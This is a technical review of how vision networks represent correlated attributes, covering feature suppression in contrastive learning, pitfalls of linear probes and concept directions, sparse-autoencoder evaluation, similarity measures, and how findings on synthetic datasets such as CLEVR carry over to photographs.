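No single score is enough. Joshi and colleagues built representations by formula instead of training networks, so any wrong score had to come from the metric. They found that the disentanglement part of DCI penalized correct representations of correlated attributes, yet gave a perfect score to a representation that had lost nine of ten attributes. The most robust measure was *R*², the share of an attribute's variance that a linear probe can predict from all the coordinates together. But *R*² avoids many of these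 errors because it doesn't test whether attributes are in separate coordinates, so it gives full marks to the sum-and-difference code.

### Contrastive learning can drop an attribute

A VAE has to reconstruct the whole image, so it has a reason to keep every visible attribute. Contrastive learning does not. It creates two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it and shifting its colours, and trains an encoder to recognise which versions belong together. For one version of an image, a common form of the loss is

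*L* = −log [ e^(*s*⁺/*τ*) / (e^(*s*⁺/*τ*) + Σ e^(*sᵢ*⁻/*τ*)) ].

Here *s*⁺ is the similarity between an altered image's code and its partner's, the *sᵢ*⁻ are the similarities between that code and those of versions of other images, and the temperature *τ* sets how much weight the most similar of those get. Encoding any attribute that survives the alterations and distinguishes the images lowers the loss, but once one attribute makes the task easy, learning another lowers it little further.

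Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, demonstrated this with two handwritten digits on one canvas. They kept one digit 20 pixels wide and enlarged the other. After training with SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, they froze the network and used a linear probe to identify small digits:

| Width of the other digit | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
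| SimCLR | 98.7% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| Trained with labels | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Untrained network | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

When the other digit was 80 pixels wide, the network recognized small digits barely more accurately than a network with random weights. A lower temperature raised the accuracy to only 39.9%.

In another test, Chen and colleagues gave each image a random number, encoded in extra channels alongside red, green and blue, and kept it the same in both versions of the image. A few bits were enough to ruin the representation of the picture. With 16 bits there are 65,536 possible numbers, so in a batch of 256 images, fewer than 1% share their number with another. The encoder can then match the two versions of almost every image using the number alone. The extra bits had much less effect on a VAE of the same size.

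The random number was uncorrelated with the picture's content, so this problem differs from the shortcuts in earlier sections, where both attributes predict the label. In contrastive training, two attributes can compete even when they are independent, because either one identifies the image.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that for every attribute, an encoder that ignores it and another that preserves it can both reach the lowest possible contrastive loss. The proof assumes that the attributes are independent, that each is spread evenly over a sphere, and that the encoder compares each image with unlimited others. An encoder that outputs only colour, for instance, minimises the loss because it gives both versions of an image the same code and spreads different images evenly over the sphere.

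Among 33 encoders trained with different settings on Trifeature, where colour, shape and texture are independent, those with a lower loss represented colour better but shape and texture worse. Making the task harder, either by lowering the temperature or by choosing more similar images for comparison, improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. Texture was always easier to read from the encoders than shape, whereas Hermann and Lampinen had found the opposite in networks trained with labels. Cropping may explain the difference, since part of an object still shows its texture but not its whole outline.

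Their theory also explains the trade-off. If all the images being compared have the same colour, colour can't help to tell them apart, so an encoder that minimises the loss will discard it. Robinson and colleagues therefore made the task harder without holding any attribute constant. They subtracted a small amount from *s*⁺, added it to each *sᵢ*⁻, and averaged the resulting loss with the ordinary one. This improved the encoding of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures they tried. The gain on a 100-class set of photographs was small, from 80.4% to 81.1% at best.

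Later work has found other contributing causes and remedies. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) proves, in a simplified model, that an encoder with too few output dimensions keeps only the attributes that best distinguish the images. Larger outputs reduced the damage from random bits in images of handwritten digits. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) proposes training in stages so that each adds attributes the earlier ones missed. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a study of sound recordings, criticizes such remedies for changing the loss or the choice of comparisons but not the dataset.

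*Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) shows that the problem persists. It adds a different watermark to the corner of each photograph in a small standard dataset, and SimCLR's loss drops quickly to zero once the encoder has learned the watermarks. The paper proposes replacing the contrastive loss with a test of conditional independence.

Researchers also disagree on how much information about an attribute must be lost before it counts as suppressed. Robinson and colleagues call an attribute suppressed only if the representations are distributed the same way whatever its value. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), a study of diagnosing a form of leukaemia, counts any error in recovering a target attribute from the representation as suppression. SimCLR could still identify the small digit 87.5% of the time, so the digit was suppressed only by the second definition.

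## What does a probe show about a representation when attributes are correlated?

Much of the evidence in earlier sections comes from linear probes, including the finding that contrastive training can lose information about a small digit. But when shape and colour are correlated, a probe for shape can score well by using colour. A researcher who controls the images can detect this and usually prevent it.

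### Readable and used

A linear probe gives a set of weights as well as an accuracy. The weights define a direction in the representation, often called a concept direction, along which the attribute varies. Researchers use such directions to look for the attribute in new images, and to add or remove it by shifting the activations.

Showing that the network uses the attribute requires an intervention, such as copying activations between images, as Huang and Chang did. The probe's accuracy and direction are not enough. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) intervened in a small network with 32 binary inputs and a separate output for each of two attributes. The easy attribute was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The network had learned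 both perfectly.

For each attribute, the researchers took the difference between the expected activations with the attribute present and with it absent, and added multiples of that difference to the network's activations. A large enough shift along the easy direction reversed every answer about the easy attribute and none about the hard one. Shifts along the hard direction did the opposite, unless they were extremely large. So each attribute could be read from its direction, and the network used that direction to answer. The two effects separated this cleanly partly because the attributes were independent in the data.

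### Controls for a probe

An untrained network provides a baseline. In the networks just described, a probe decoded the easy attribute with at least 98% accuracy before any training, and Hermann and Lampinen's probes decoded colour perfectly from random weights. A high score after training is therefore weak evidence of what training did unless the untrained score is much lower.

The choice of images for the probe matters just as much. Take the cubes and spheres from earlier, where 95% of the objects follow the pattern that cubes are red and spheres are blue. Suppose one representation contains only colour. Another contains colour and also a noisy code for shape, which is +1 for cubes and −1 for spheres plus random noise with a variance of 1. The best possible linear probes for shape would score as follows:

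| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Colour only | Colour and noisy shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated images | Correlated images | 95% | 96% |
| Correlated images | Balanced images | 50% | 66% |
| Balanced images | Balanced images | 50% | 84% |

The two representations are almost impossible to tell apart when the probe is trained and tested on correlated images. Balancing only the test images separates them but understates the strength of the shape code, because the probe has learned to give colour more weight than the noisy shape signal. Only a probe trained and tested on balanced images assesses both representations correctly.

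As a further check, a shape probe can be run on matched pairs of images that differ only in one object's colour. If its output changes within a pair, the probe depends partly on colour. Subtracting one image's representation from the other's also gives a direct estimate of the colour direction, since everything else in the scene cancels.

### Two ways to estimate a direction

Correlation can also distort a concept direction in a way that accuracy doesn't reveal. Let *s* be +1 for a cube and −1 for a sphere, and *c* be +1 for red and −1 for blue. Suppose that the network represents each image as

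*h* = *su* + *cv*,

where *u* and *v* are perpendicular directions of length 1. This representation is perfectly disentangled. Both shapes and both colours are equally common, and the correlation between *s* and *c* is φ = 0.9, as in the example above.

The simplest estimate of the shape direction is the average representation of the cubes minus that of the spheres. The average colour value of the cubes is 0.9, so their average representation is *u* + 0.9*v*. For the spheres it is −*u* − 0.9*v*. The difference is 2(*u* + φ*v*), and its cosine with the true direction *u* is

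1 / √(1 + φ²) = 1 / √1.81 ≈ 0.74,

which is an angle of 42 degrees. The same method puts the colour direction at φ*u* + *v*. The cosine between the two estimates is 2φ/(1 + φ²), or 0.994. A researcher who compared them would conclude that the network hardly distinguishes shape from colour, although it codes them at right angles.

The estimated shape direction classifies every object correctly, so measuring its accuracy doesn't reveal that it also includes colour. A blue cube, for example, scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 along this direction, which is still on the cubes' side of zero. The error appears only when someone uses the direction to change an image's representation. Moving a blue sphere far enough to make it a cube raises its shape value from −1 to +1, but also raises its colour value from −1 to +0.8, so it becomes almost red.

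A least-squares probe instead looks for the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimise

Σ (*s* − *w*·*h* − *b*)².

With *w* = *u* and *b* = 0 the error is zero, and if all four combinations occur, no other direction in the plane of *u* and *v* achieves that. The probe therefore recovers the true direction despite the correlation. It still does so when one combination is missing, because the other three determine the weights.

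If blue cubes and red spheres are both missing, however, *s* equals *c* in every image, so the error is zero for any *w* = *au* + (1 − *a*)*v*, including *u* and *v* themselves. Many probes include a penalty on large weights, which leads to the halfway point, (*u* + *v*)/2. This is 45 degrees from the true direction and gives a blue cube a score of zero. Changing the formula would not help, because these images contain nothing that distinguishes the shape direction from the colour direction.

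Real representations are also noisy, and the noise brings back some of the error. With noise of variance 0.1 on both coordinates, the least-squares direction is off by 17 degrees, and with a variance of 1 it is off by 37. The probe uses colour to compensate for the noise in shape, just as Funke and Vicol's linear model used the other measurement. As the noise grows, the least-squares direction approaches the difference of averages. On balanced images φ is zero, so both methods find the right direction at any noise level, given enough images.

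### Forcing directions apart

Balanced images are often unavailable, so Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, tried to correct the directions afterwards. Their starting point is a least-squares fit that predicts the activations from the label, not the label from the activations. For a yes/no attribute, this gives half the difference of class averages, so it has the problem described above. They then adjust all the directions together to minimise

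*L* = *L*(fit) + *α* ‖*CC*ᵀ − *I*‖².

Each row of *C* is one direction, and *CC*ᵀ contains the cosines between the directions. If all the directions were perpendicular, *CC*ᵀ would equal the identity matrix *I*. A larger *α* pushes the directions apart more strongly.

One of the tests used FunnyBirds, a dataset of synthetic birds assembled from interchangeable parts. Erogullari and colleagues paired each of the four beak types with one of three tails. Each beak appeared with its partner tail 70% of the time and with one of the other two tails 30% of the time. The resulting correlation is weaker than the 70% figure suggests. If the four beaks are equally common, the correlation coefficient φ is about 0.53 between a beak and a partner tail it doesn't share, and only 0.32 for the two beaks that share a partner tail.

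After 300 rounds of adjustment, the directions were perpendicular or nearly perpendicular for both the birds and the CelebA photographs. They still ranked images with an attribute above images without it almost as well as before. But the worked example shows that a direction can rank images perfectly and still be 42 degrees off, so the ranking is weak evidence that the new directions are right.

A better test was to remove a concept from a network and measure the effect. The researchers added a timestamp to 40% of the images of blond celebrities and 0.5% of the others, so that a network classifying hair colour would learn to use it. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Removing the original timestamp direction from the network's activations made it only slightly more robust to timestamps and sharply reduced its accuracy on clean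 images. When they removed the adjusted direction instead, the network did well on both timestamped and clean images. In a similar test with an image generator, the original direction for "necktie" also added moustaches and glasses, while the adjusted one added mainly the necktie.

The penalty assumes that the network codes different attributes at right angles. This is true in the worked example, where moving the two estimates apart by equal angles until they are perpendicular gives exactly *u* and *v*. But suppose the network codes colour three times as strongly as shape. The estimated shape direction is then 70 degrees off and the colour direction 17 degrees off. Moving them apart by equal angles until they are perpendicular leaves both about 26 degrees off, so shape improves and colour gets worse. In CelebA too, Erogullari and colleagues found that the adjustment improved the ranking for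 some attributes, most of all "pale skin", and worsened it for others, especially "young". With synthetic birds, researchers can check the adjusted directions directly by rendering a balanced set and comparing them with the directions estimated from it.

### Background information in the foreground

Correlation in the training data can also change where a network stores an attribute. Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026), in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, studied this in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. They used Waterbirds, whose backgrounds are pasted in, and a set of photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. Each training set had two versions, one in which the animal and its surroundings were independent and one in which they agreed 95% of the time.

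The researchers averaged each network's features over the pixels that truly belonged to the animal, reduced them to a few main components, and trained a probe to predict the background from them. The probe's images were balanced, so it could not infer the background from the type of animal. The background was easier to predict when the network had been trained on correlated data, and this effect was clear for birds but weaker for cats and dogs. The informative result is this increase with correlation, because each feature takes in part of the surrounding image and would carry some background information anyway.

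The networks' predictions also changed. With a ResNet-50 and the standard loss, the share of bird pixels labelled as the wrong type of bird rose from 5.7% to 12.6%, while the share missed altogether rose only from 2.6% to 4.0%. For the cats and dogs, mislabelling rose in six of the eight combinations of network and training method and fell in the other two.

To see whether the background in the test image caused these errors, Achara and colleagues painted over it with a uniform colour. The networks trained on correlated data still mislabelled modestly more of the animal than those trained on balanced data, so some of the extra errors must come from how they process the animal itself. When the researchers painted over the animal and kept the background, the difference for the birds was larger, which confirms that the networks also relied on the background.

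### What leaks into an answer

A probe can also show how much irrelevant information remains by the time a network answers. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed CLEVR images to three models that process images and text, and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word". Logits are the scores such a model gives to every word or word fragment it could produce next. The scene records let the researchers check separately for information about the queried object and about the other objects.

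They used 2,400 images and asked about every object in them, which gave 15,600 questions with the answer yes. They also blurred or added noise to the images, and kept all versions of an image on the same side of the split between training and test data. These are the results for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B:

| The probe receives | Colour of queried object | Size of queried object | Error in number of other objects |
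|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Activations at the best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Two highest logits | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Twice as many logits as layers | 85% | 81% | 1.27 |
| Only the 20 highest for each answer | 48% | 67% | 1.55 |

The top two logits are essentially "yes" and "no", and they contain little besides the answer and how noisy the image is. A probe could predict the queried object's colour as accurately from 66 to 82 logits, depending on the model, as from the best layer. Information about the other objects was much weaker. Across their four attributes, balanced accuracy for this model was 65% to 87% at the best layer and 50% to 64% from the larger set of logits. The paper describes accuracy at the best layer as near the ceiling for all background attributes, but the lower figures in that range don't fit this description.

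Some of this information could come from the question instead of the image. Every question names the object's shape, and, as expected, probes predict shape perfectly. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore scored the other attributes separately depending on whether the question mentioned them. Probes did better on mentioned attributes but could also predict unmentioned ones, such as the size of the blue sphere. Information about unmentioned attributes must come from the image or from a correlation with something in the question.

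The background results have a similar but less obvious problem. Each question uses the fewest words that single out the object. If the answer to "Is there a cylinder?" is yes, the scene therefore has only one cylinder, and "grey rubber cube" implies that leaving out a word would have made the description ambiguous. A probe could learn these rules without any visual information. Giving the models the same questions with a blank image would measure how much the rules contribute to the results, much as Johnson and colleagues did with a model that received only CLEVR's questions.

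The study shows that a probe can read information that is irrelevant to the answer. The size of a sphere has no bearing on whether a blue sphere exists, yet it affects the scores (logits) of words that the model does not choose. This matters for privacy because many commercial services reveal the top 20 logits, and probes given only those beat chance after training on as few as 100 questions.

### Sparse autoencoders on controlled pairs

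Probes can only find attributes that someone has labelled, but a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. It turns a representation into a longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero for any given image, and learns to rebuild the representation from them. Researchers hope that each latent will respond to one recognisable attribute.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested this on CLIP and DINOv2 representations in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They first matched each labelled attribute with up to three latents whose activity best predicted it in ordinary photographs. Such a match may rest on a correlation. For instance, the latent that best matched "sports ball" responded most strongly to four tennis scenes, one of which showed no ball.

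They therefore made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, 2,933 of birds and 2,534 of everyday scenes. In the bird pairs, a solid breast might become spotted. In the scenes, every object of one kind disappears. The score for a set of pairs is

*T* = Δ(added) − Δ(removed),

where each Δ is the average change in whether any matched latent is active. If the latents for "spotted" switch on in half of the pairs and those for "solid" switch off in 40%, with no changes in the wrong direction, *T* is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The maximum is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, where nothing is added.

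An untrained autoencoder was again a useful control. It scored close to zero on the pairs, as it should. But an older measure, which checks whether images keep the same nearest neighbours, gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score than the trained ones. Another, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are, barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Matching scores for untrained autoencoders also rose with the number of latents, because more latents give more chances of a match by luck, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the untrained scores as a baseline.

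Even after the subtraction, a better match did not always mean a better response to the edited images. For one common type of autoencoder, trained on CLIP's representations of birds, the match kept improving up to 2,048 latents, while the score on the pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. Across autoencoders tested on everyday scenes, the two scores were nearly unrelated when an attribute could have three latents, and negatively related when it could have only one. The researchers recommend a moderate number of latents, though the best number depended on the autoencoder type and dataset. The latents never matched the attributes as well as ordinary linear probes trained with labels.

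An image-editing model produced these pairs, so they are less clean than rendered ones. People checked every pair of everyday scenes, but only the bird pairs that a classifier had flagged. They later rejected about 11% of a sample of unflagged bird pairs. Latents matched to attributes that should have stayed the same switched on or off in 21% of cases for the birds and 12% for the scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but for the birds it is hard to tell how much comes from the autoencoder and how much from faulty edits. CLEVR pairs rendered with the same camera and lamps would largely settle that question.

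### Why similarity scores favour easy attributes

Researchers also compare whole representations, for example to test whether two networks, or a network and a brain, process images alike. Representational similarity analysis measures the distance between every pair of images in each representation, then correlates the two lists of distances. The result depends mostly on the attributes that change the representation most, which may not be the ones that matter most for the answers.

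Lampinen and colleagues measured this in their networks by predicting the activations from an easy attribute and then from a hard one, and recording the share of the variance each explained. *Representation biases*, a follow-up discussion by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that just before the output, the easy attribute explained over 50% and the hard one about 5%, although the networks got both attributes right every time. The easy attribute's share kept growing long after the networks had mastered it, particularly while they were learning the hard one.

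A simple calculation shows how this affects a similarity score. Suppose network A codes both attributes in perpendicular directions, and the easy one has ten times the variance of the hard one. Network E codes only the easy attribute and network H only the hard one. If the attributes are independent and balanced, the squared distance between two images in network A is 40 units if they differ in the easy attribute, plus 4 if they differ in the hard one. The correlation of these distances with network E's is 40/√(40² + 4²), or 0.995, and with network H's it is 0.10. By this measure, network A is almost identical to E and has little in common with H, although E and H each code one of A's two attributes.

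The real networks showed the same pattern. More strangely, two networks trained on the same hard attributes could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that had learned only easy ones. This is partly because a hard attribute can be computed in several ways. Its four inputs have 16 possible patterns, and networks can group them differently while computing the same answer. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues both counted the variance explained by all 16 patterns and trained the hard attribute first, but neither step was enough alone.

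How strongly a network represents an attribute depends on more than how difficult the attribute is to learn, and difficulty doesn't always have the same effect. An attribute present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in half. When trained to name the colour, shape and texture of a single object, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, but ResNets represented shape most strongly, even though both learned shape last. When the images had three objects and the networks also had to compare two of them, both types represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. So the attribute behind a high similarity score isn't necessarily the easiest one.

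"Bias" may not be the right word, since the differences in variance are real and have effects. Smaller shifts are enough to reverse answers about the hard attribute, and new classifiers trained on these representations prefer the easy attribute when both predict the label equally well. In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues accept much of this objection but reply that they are concerned with bias in the conclusions researchers draw from the comparison.

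They also doubt that a different formula would solve the problem. Measuring angles instead of distances gave similar results, and ignoring variance would give noise as much weight as the attributes. Interventions provide stronger evidence, but researchers usually use the same variance-based methods to choose what to intervene on, so they may never test the hard attribute.

With a fully specified dataset, the researcher can partly avoid this problem by holding the easy attribute constant. If every image in the comparison has the same value of that attribute, it no longer contributes to any distance in network A, and the correlation with network H rises from 0.10 to 1. The researcher still has to know which attribute to hold constant, and has to repeat the comparison for each attribute that might be hiding another.

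## What can mislead in a synthetic dataset, and do its results hold for photographs?

Researchers use labels to balance an attribute or hold it constant, but a network receives only pixels. Attributes with independent labels can still change the same pixels, so some findings on synthetic images depend partly on the renderer. Findings that don't depend on the renderer may also fail to hold for photographs.

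### Independent labels, dependent pixels

The area an object covers in a CLEVR image depends on its size, its shape and its distance from the camera. As given earlier, the area ratio is about four to one for large and small objects, and two to one for cubes and spheres. Moving an object from the back of the scene to the front multiplies its area by up to 3.5. If the objects are all unobstructed cubes and spheres, and this distance factor is uniformly distributed on a logarithmic scale, the best classifier given only the area identifies the shape 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If it is also given the size label, it reaches 78%.

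A representation that encodes only size and area would seem to contain shape, even if the labels are perfectly balanced, because a probe could predict shape from those two. One control is to train a second probe on simple measurements, such as each object's area and average colour, and see how much better the probe on the network's representation does. These measurements require the pixel mask that CLEVR's script makes for its visibility check but doesn't save with the dataset.

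Material has a similar problem. CLEVR's metal objects have bright reflections of the lamps, its rubber objects are matte, and none of its eight colours is white. The rule "anything with a white spot is metal" is therefore right for nearly every object, and rebalancing the labels can't expose it. A network that had learned this rule would probably classify a glossy plastic ball as metal. The reflections also change an object's average colour, so a matched pair meant to differ only in material also differs slightly in colour.

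Objects at the back of a CLEVR scene are more likely to be partly hidden, so if a network names their shapes less accurately, the cause may be distance or occlusion. An object's position in the picture also indicates its distance, because all CLEVR objects stand on the same flat ground and the camera barely moves. The higher an object's base is in the picture, the further away it is, and a network can use this to work out the object's true size. The same rule would fail in a photograph of a kitchen, where a cup on a high shelf may be closer than the table.

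### The settings file decides which attribute is easy

An attribute's availability depends on choices a designer may have made for convenience. CLEVR has eight colours but only three shapes, two sizes and two materials, so knowing an object's colour provides three bits of information, its shape 1.6, and its size or material one bit each. Contrastive learning rewards a network for telling images apart, so colour is the most useful of the four. If CLEVR had two colours and eight materials, material might be more useful than colour.

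Object size and colour contrast also affect the results, as explained earlier, so a ranking of attributes may reflect the settings used to generate the images more than the network.

### Methods that worked only on clean images

CLEVR's plain colours can also make a weak method look good. By 2021, several methods could divide CLEVR images into objects without labels. *CLEVRTEX* (Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht, 2021) tested ten of them on harder images. Like CLEVR scenes, these contain three to ten objects, but each object and the background has one of 60 detailed materials, such as brick, fabric or forest floor. The dataset also adds a monkey's head to CLEVR's three shapes.

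They trained the methods separately on each dataset and scored them by mean intersection over union. This divides the area that a predicted region shares with the true one by the area that either covers, and averages the result over regions. They also tried versions in which only the objects or only the background had texture:

| Method | CLEVR | CLEVRTEX | Textured objects only | Textured background only |
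|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAIR (modified) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 39.3% | 0.0% |
| GNM | 59.9% | 42.3% | 26.5% | 49.8% |
| MarioNette | 56.8% | 10.5% | 10.2% | 11.5% |
| eMORL | 50.2% | 12.6% | 29.4% | 22.9% |
| DTI-Sprites | 48.7% | 33.8% | 36.0% | 38.8% |
| IODINE | 45.1% | 29.2% | 23.8% | 39.9% |
| Slot Attention | 36.6% | 22.6% | 39.3% | 62.6% |
| MONet | 30.7% | 19.8% | 38.7% | 23.7% |
| SPACE | 26.3% | 9.1% | 32.0% | 16.1% |
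| Genesis-V2 | 9.5% | 7.9% | 24.4% | 14.4% |

Every method did worse on CLEVRTEX than on CLEVR. SPAIR, the best on CLEVR, treated the whole image as background on CLEVRTEX. The rank correlation between the first two columns is only 0.15, or 0.58 without SPAIR. Someone choosing a method by its CLEVR score could therefore have chosen one that fails on CLEVRTEX.

Some of these numbers are unreliable. Slot Attention's score on CLEVR had a standard deviation of 25 points over three training runs, so its 14-point drop could be due to chance. The paper lists the same score and reconstruction error for SPAIR and Slot Attention with textured objects, which looks like a copying mistake. An updated version of eMORL from its developers reached 30.2% on CLEVRTEX, so part of the drop in performance may have come from settings chosen for simpler images.

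Results on two further test sets suggest why the methods failed. The score of GNM, the best method on CLEVRTEX, barely changed with materials and shapes that were not in its training data, going from 42.3% to 40.8%. It fell to 17.6% when every object in a scene had the same material as the background. GNM evidently relied on objects looking different from their surroundings, which they nearly always do in CLEVR. Karazija and colleagues found that the other methods that could partly handle texture also tended to group pixels by appearance.

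These results are now history. Rubinstein and colleagues argued in 2025 that newer segmentation models had largely solved the problem of separating objects.

### Models trained on other people's images

In all the CLEVRTEX tests, the researchers controlled both the training and the test images. With a pretrained model such as CLIP, researchers control only the test images. Suppose such a model identifies red cubes as cubes more often than purple ones on a balanced test set. The model may have learned a correlation between colour and shape, or it may have seen few purple objects of any shape. Training the network from scratch on equal numbers of red and purple objects would rule out the second explanation.

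Researchers also cannot be sure that a combination is new to a pretrained model. CLEVR's images, questions and code have been public for years, and large models may have trained on them, so a high score could reflect memory of the dataset. Rendering new scenes with the same script rules out memory of particular images, and a clearly lower score on the new images than on the published ones would suggest that the model had memorised some of the published images. But a model trained on CLEVR would still have seen the same shapes, colours and question wording before.

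A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may have been trained on few images of rendered blocks. Researchers can regain some control by training a small version of the model on data they design, or by training on a large collection of photographs after changing its correlations.

### What carries over to photographs

A failure on synthetic images can refute a general claim about a method. For example, if contrastive learning loses a single small digit from its representation of an image, it does not preserve every visible attribute. A success supports a narrower conclusion, so a method that separates shape from size on dSprites has been shown to separate attributes only in similar images. Photographs may lack whatever made the task easy, just as CLEVRTEX lacked what made simpler images easy for SPAIR.

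Even when a synthetic dataset refutes a claim, it doesn't show how often the failure happens in practice, since the failure may need a perfect correlation or a tiny network. Researchers have to check that on photographs, which seldom have all the necessary labels. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) matched concepts between networks that process photographs. They had no true concepts to compare the matches with, so they used indirect scores and ran a study to check that people could recognise the high-scoring matches more easily.

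Hermann and colleagues moved in steps from their circles and squares towards photographs. They trained ResNet-18 networks on Waterbirds images, keeping the bird's predictivity at 99% while raising the background's. Accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell where they conflicted, and both changes were much larger than for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background reduced the reliance on it, and the effect also appeared in networks pretrained on ImageNet.

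The comparison with an optimal classifier is less reliable here than for the circles, because a bird in a photograph may be hard to identify, and it then makes sense to rely partly on the background.

Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in unedited celebrity photographs, where the networks had to predict the label "attractive" and the shortcut attribute was smiling. But the people who assigned that label may have found smiling faces more attractive, which would make smiling partly a core attribute.

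MPI3D allows a cleaner comparison, because it has rendered images and photographs of the same robot arm with the same attribute values. Muhammad Waleed Gondal and others, who released it in 2019, reported that models trained on the simulated images transferred poorly to the photographs, but that the simulated images were useful for choosing which method and settings to use on the photographs. Uselis and colleagues' finding that more images can't replace more combinations of attribute values also held on the photographs. The photographs show a single object against a simple background, though, so MPI3D doesn't test whether results hold for ordinary, cluttered scenes.

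The medical benchmark by Müller and Berens shows a similar split between choosing a method and predicting its results. They built the same 95% correlation into handwritten digits, chest X-rays and eye scans. For the digits, the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and the shortcut attribute was the thickness of the strokes. They compared a standard network with nine ways of reducing its reliance on the shortcut. These are some of the scores with the correlation inverted, where 50% is guessing:

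| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Eye scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 88% | 46% | 74% |
| Rebalancing | 97% | 84% | 90% |
| Adversarial training | 96% | 64% | 93% |
| Distance correlation penalty | 92% | 49% | 88% |
| Distance correlation penalty and rebalancing | 98% | 85% | 98% |
| Mutual information penalty | 98% | 85% | 97% |

Rebalancing shows the network the rare combinations more often. Adversarial training penalises the network if a second classifier can predict the shortcut attribute from the network's representation. The two penalties discourage any dependence between the part of the representation used for the label and the part used for the shortcut attribute.

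The ten methods ranked in nearly the same order on digits as on X-rays (rank correlation 0.98) and eye scans (0.89). But the digit results predicted the size of the effects poorly. Adversarial training was two points behind the best methods on digits and 21 points behind on X-rays. With the same correlation, the shortcut did far more harm on X-rays, where the standard network scored below chance, than on digits, where it scored 88%.

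It also took a weaker correlation to cause problems on X-rays than on digits. Several corrections already helped on X-rays at correlations of 70% to 85%, while on digits the corrections brought no substantial gains until the correlation was stronger than 85%. This may be because fluid around the lungs is harder to see than the shape of a digit.

In all three datasets, rebalancing corrected many of the answers without removing the shortcut attribute from the representation. A simple classifier could still read the attribute from the part of the representation meant for the label, with an accuracy of 84% for digits, 67% for X-rays and 80% for eye scans. Adding the distance correlation penalty reduced that accuracy to between 52% and 55%.

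### Rendered blocks and real rooms

Large pretrained models also show similar patterns on rendered and real scenes. *CVT-Bench* (Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that process images and text, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 100 new scenes from the CLEVR generator and 100 real indoor scenes. Each model received a scene from one side and had to work out how the objects would be arranged from another. For instance, an object to the left of a chair would be to its right for someone on the opposite side of the room.

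The average F1 score was 82.1% for the rendered scenes and 73.7% for the real ones. On both sets, the models did best from the original viewpoint, worst around quarter turns, and better again at half turns. A half turn only reverses each direction, but a quarter turn changes left and right into front and behind. Putting many scenes into one prompt lowered the average by 20.8 points for rendered scenes and 19.8 for real ones. When the models received one image at a time, Gemini came first and GPT-5.2 second on both sets. The other three were within about two points of each other, and their order differed between the sets.

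Much of the 8.4-point gap between the two sets probably comes from differences in the layouts, the objects or the questions, rather than from the messier look of real rooms. Vellamcheti and colleagues also ran a version without images, in which the models received only the names of the objects and the coordinates of boxes around them. The average gap, calculated from the published scores, was 10.2 points in that version and 9.2 with images. The look of the rooms can't have caused the gap in the version without images, so that gap must come from the other differences. The real scenes, for example, also had questions about what was above or below something.

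Real rooms may be slightly harder for people too. Three annotators scored 84.9% on a sample of the rendered scenes and 81.8% on real ones, but each sample covered only three scenes.

### Training on data like the web's

Other researchers trained models on data they had designed or selected, to find out how the correlations in web data affect a model. A known fault of CLIP is that it often confuses "a yellow submarine and a blue bus" with "a blue submarine and a yellow bus". It recognises the objects and colours but fails to bind each colour to its object.

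Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *CLIP Won't Learn Object-Attribute Binding from Natural Data and Here is Why*, looked for the cause of this failure in the training data. They made images of one or two handwritten digits and gave each digit a colour, size, thickness and rotation, sometimes with a swelling or a fracture. They generated the captions with a program. To choose realistic settings, they hand-labelled 100 images from a web collection, recording how many objects each image had and how fully its caption described them.

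They then trained small CLIP models from scratch. To test binding, they gave a model the true caption and one with an attribute swapped between the two digits, so guessing would score 50%. They counted only images in which the model recognised the attribute on both digits. These are the ranges of scores over the six attributes:

| Training data | Small model and batches | Larger model and batches |
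|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 50–54% | 51–74% |
| Ideal | 62–95% | 98–100% |

In the ideal data, every image had two digits, and every caption mentioned both, with an average of 3.5 attributes each. Captions with too few or too many attributes hurt binding. When a caption lists many attributes, a model can identify the right image without knowing which attribute belongs to which digit.

The ideal data also had no salience bias, which is people's tendency to describe the most striking object. Gurung and colleagues modelled this bias with a central digit that the caption always mentioned first. Binding got worse as such images became more common, and much worse when they made up more than three-quarters of the data. Over 90% of the web images they labelled had at least one salient object.

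Models recognised colour easily but learned to bind it only when most images and captions had two digits. Gurung and colleagues suspect this is because colour had seven possible values and the other attributes only two or three, so the colours and digits alone were often enough to pick out the right image. If so, colour was hard to bind partly because of the number of colours in the dataset.

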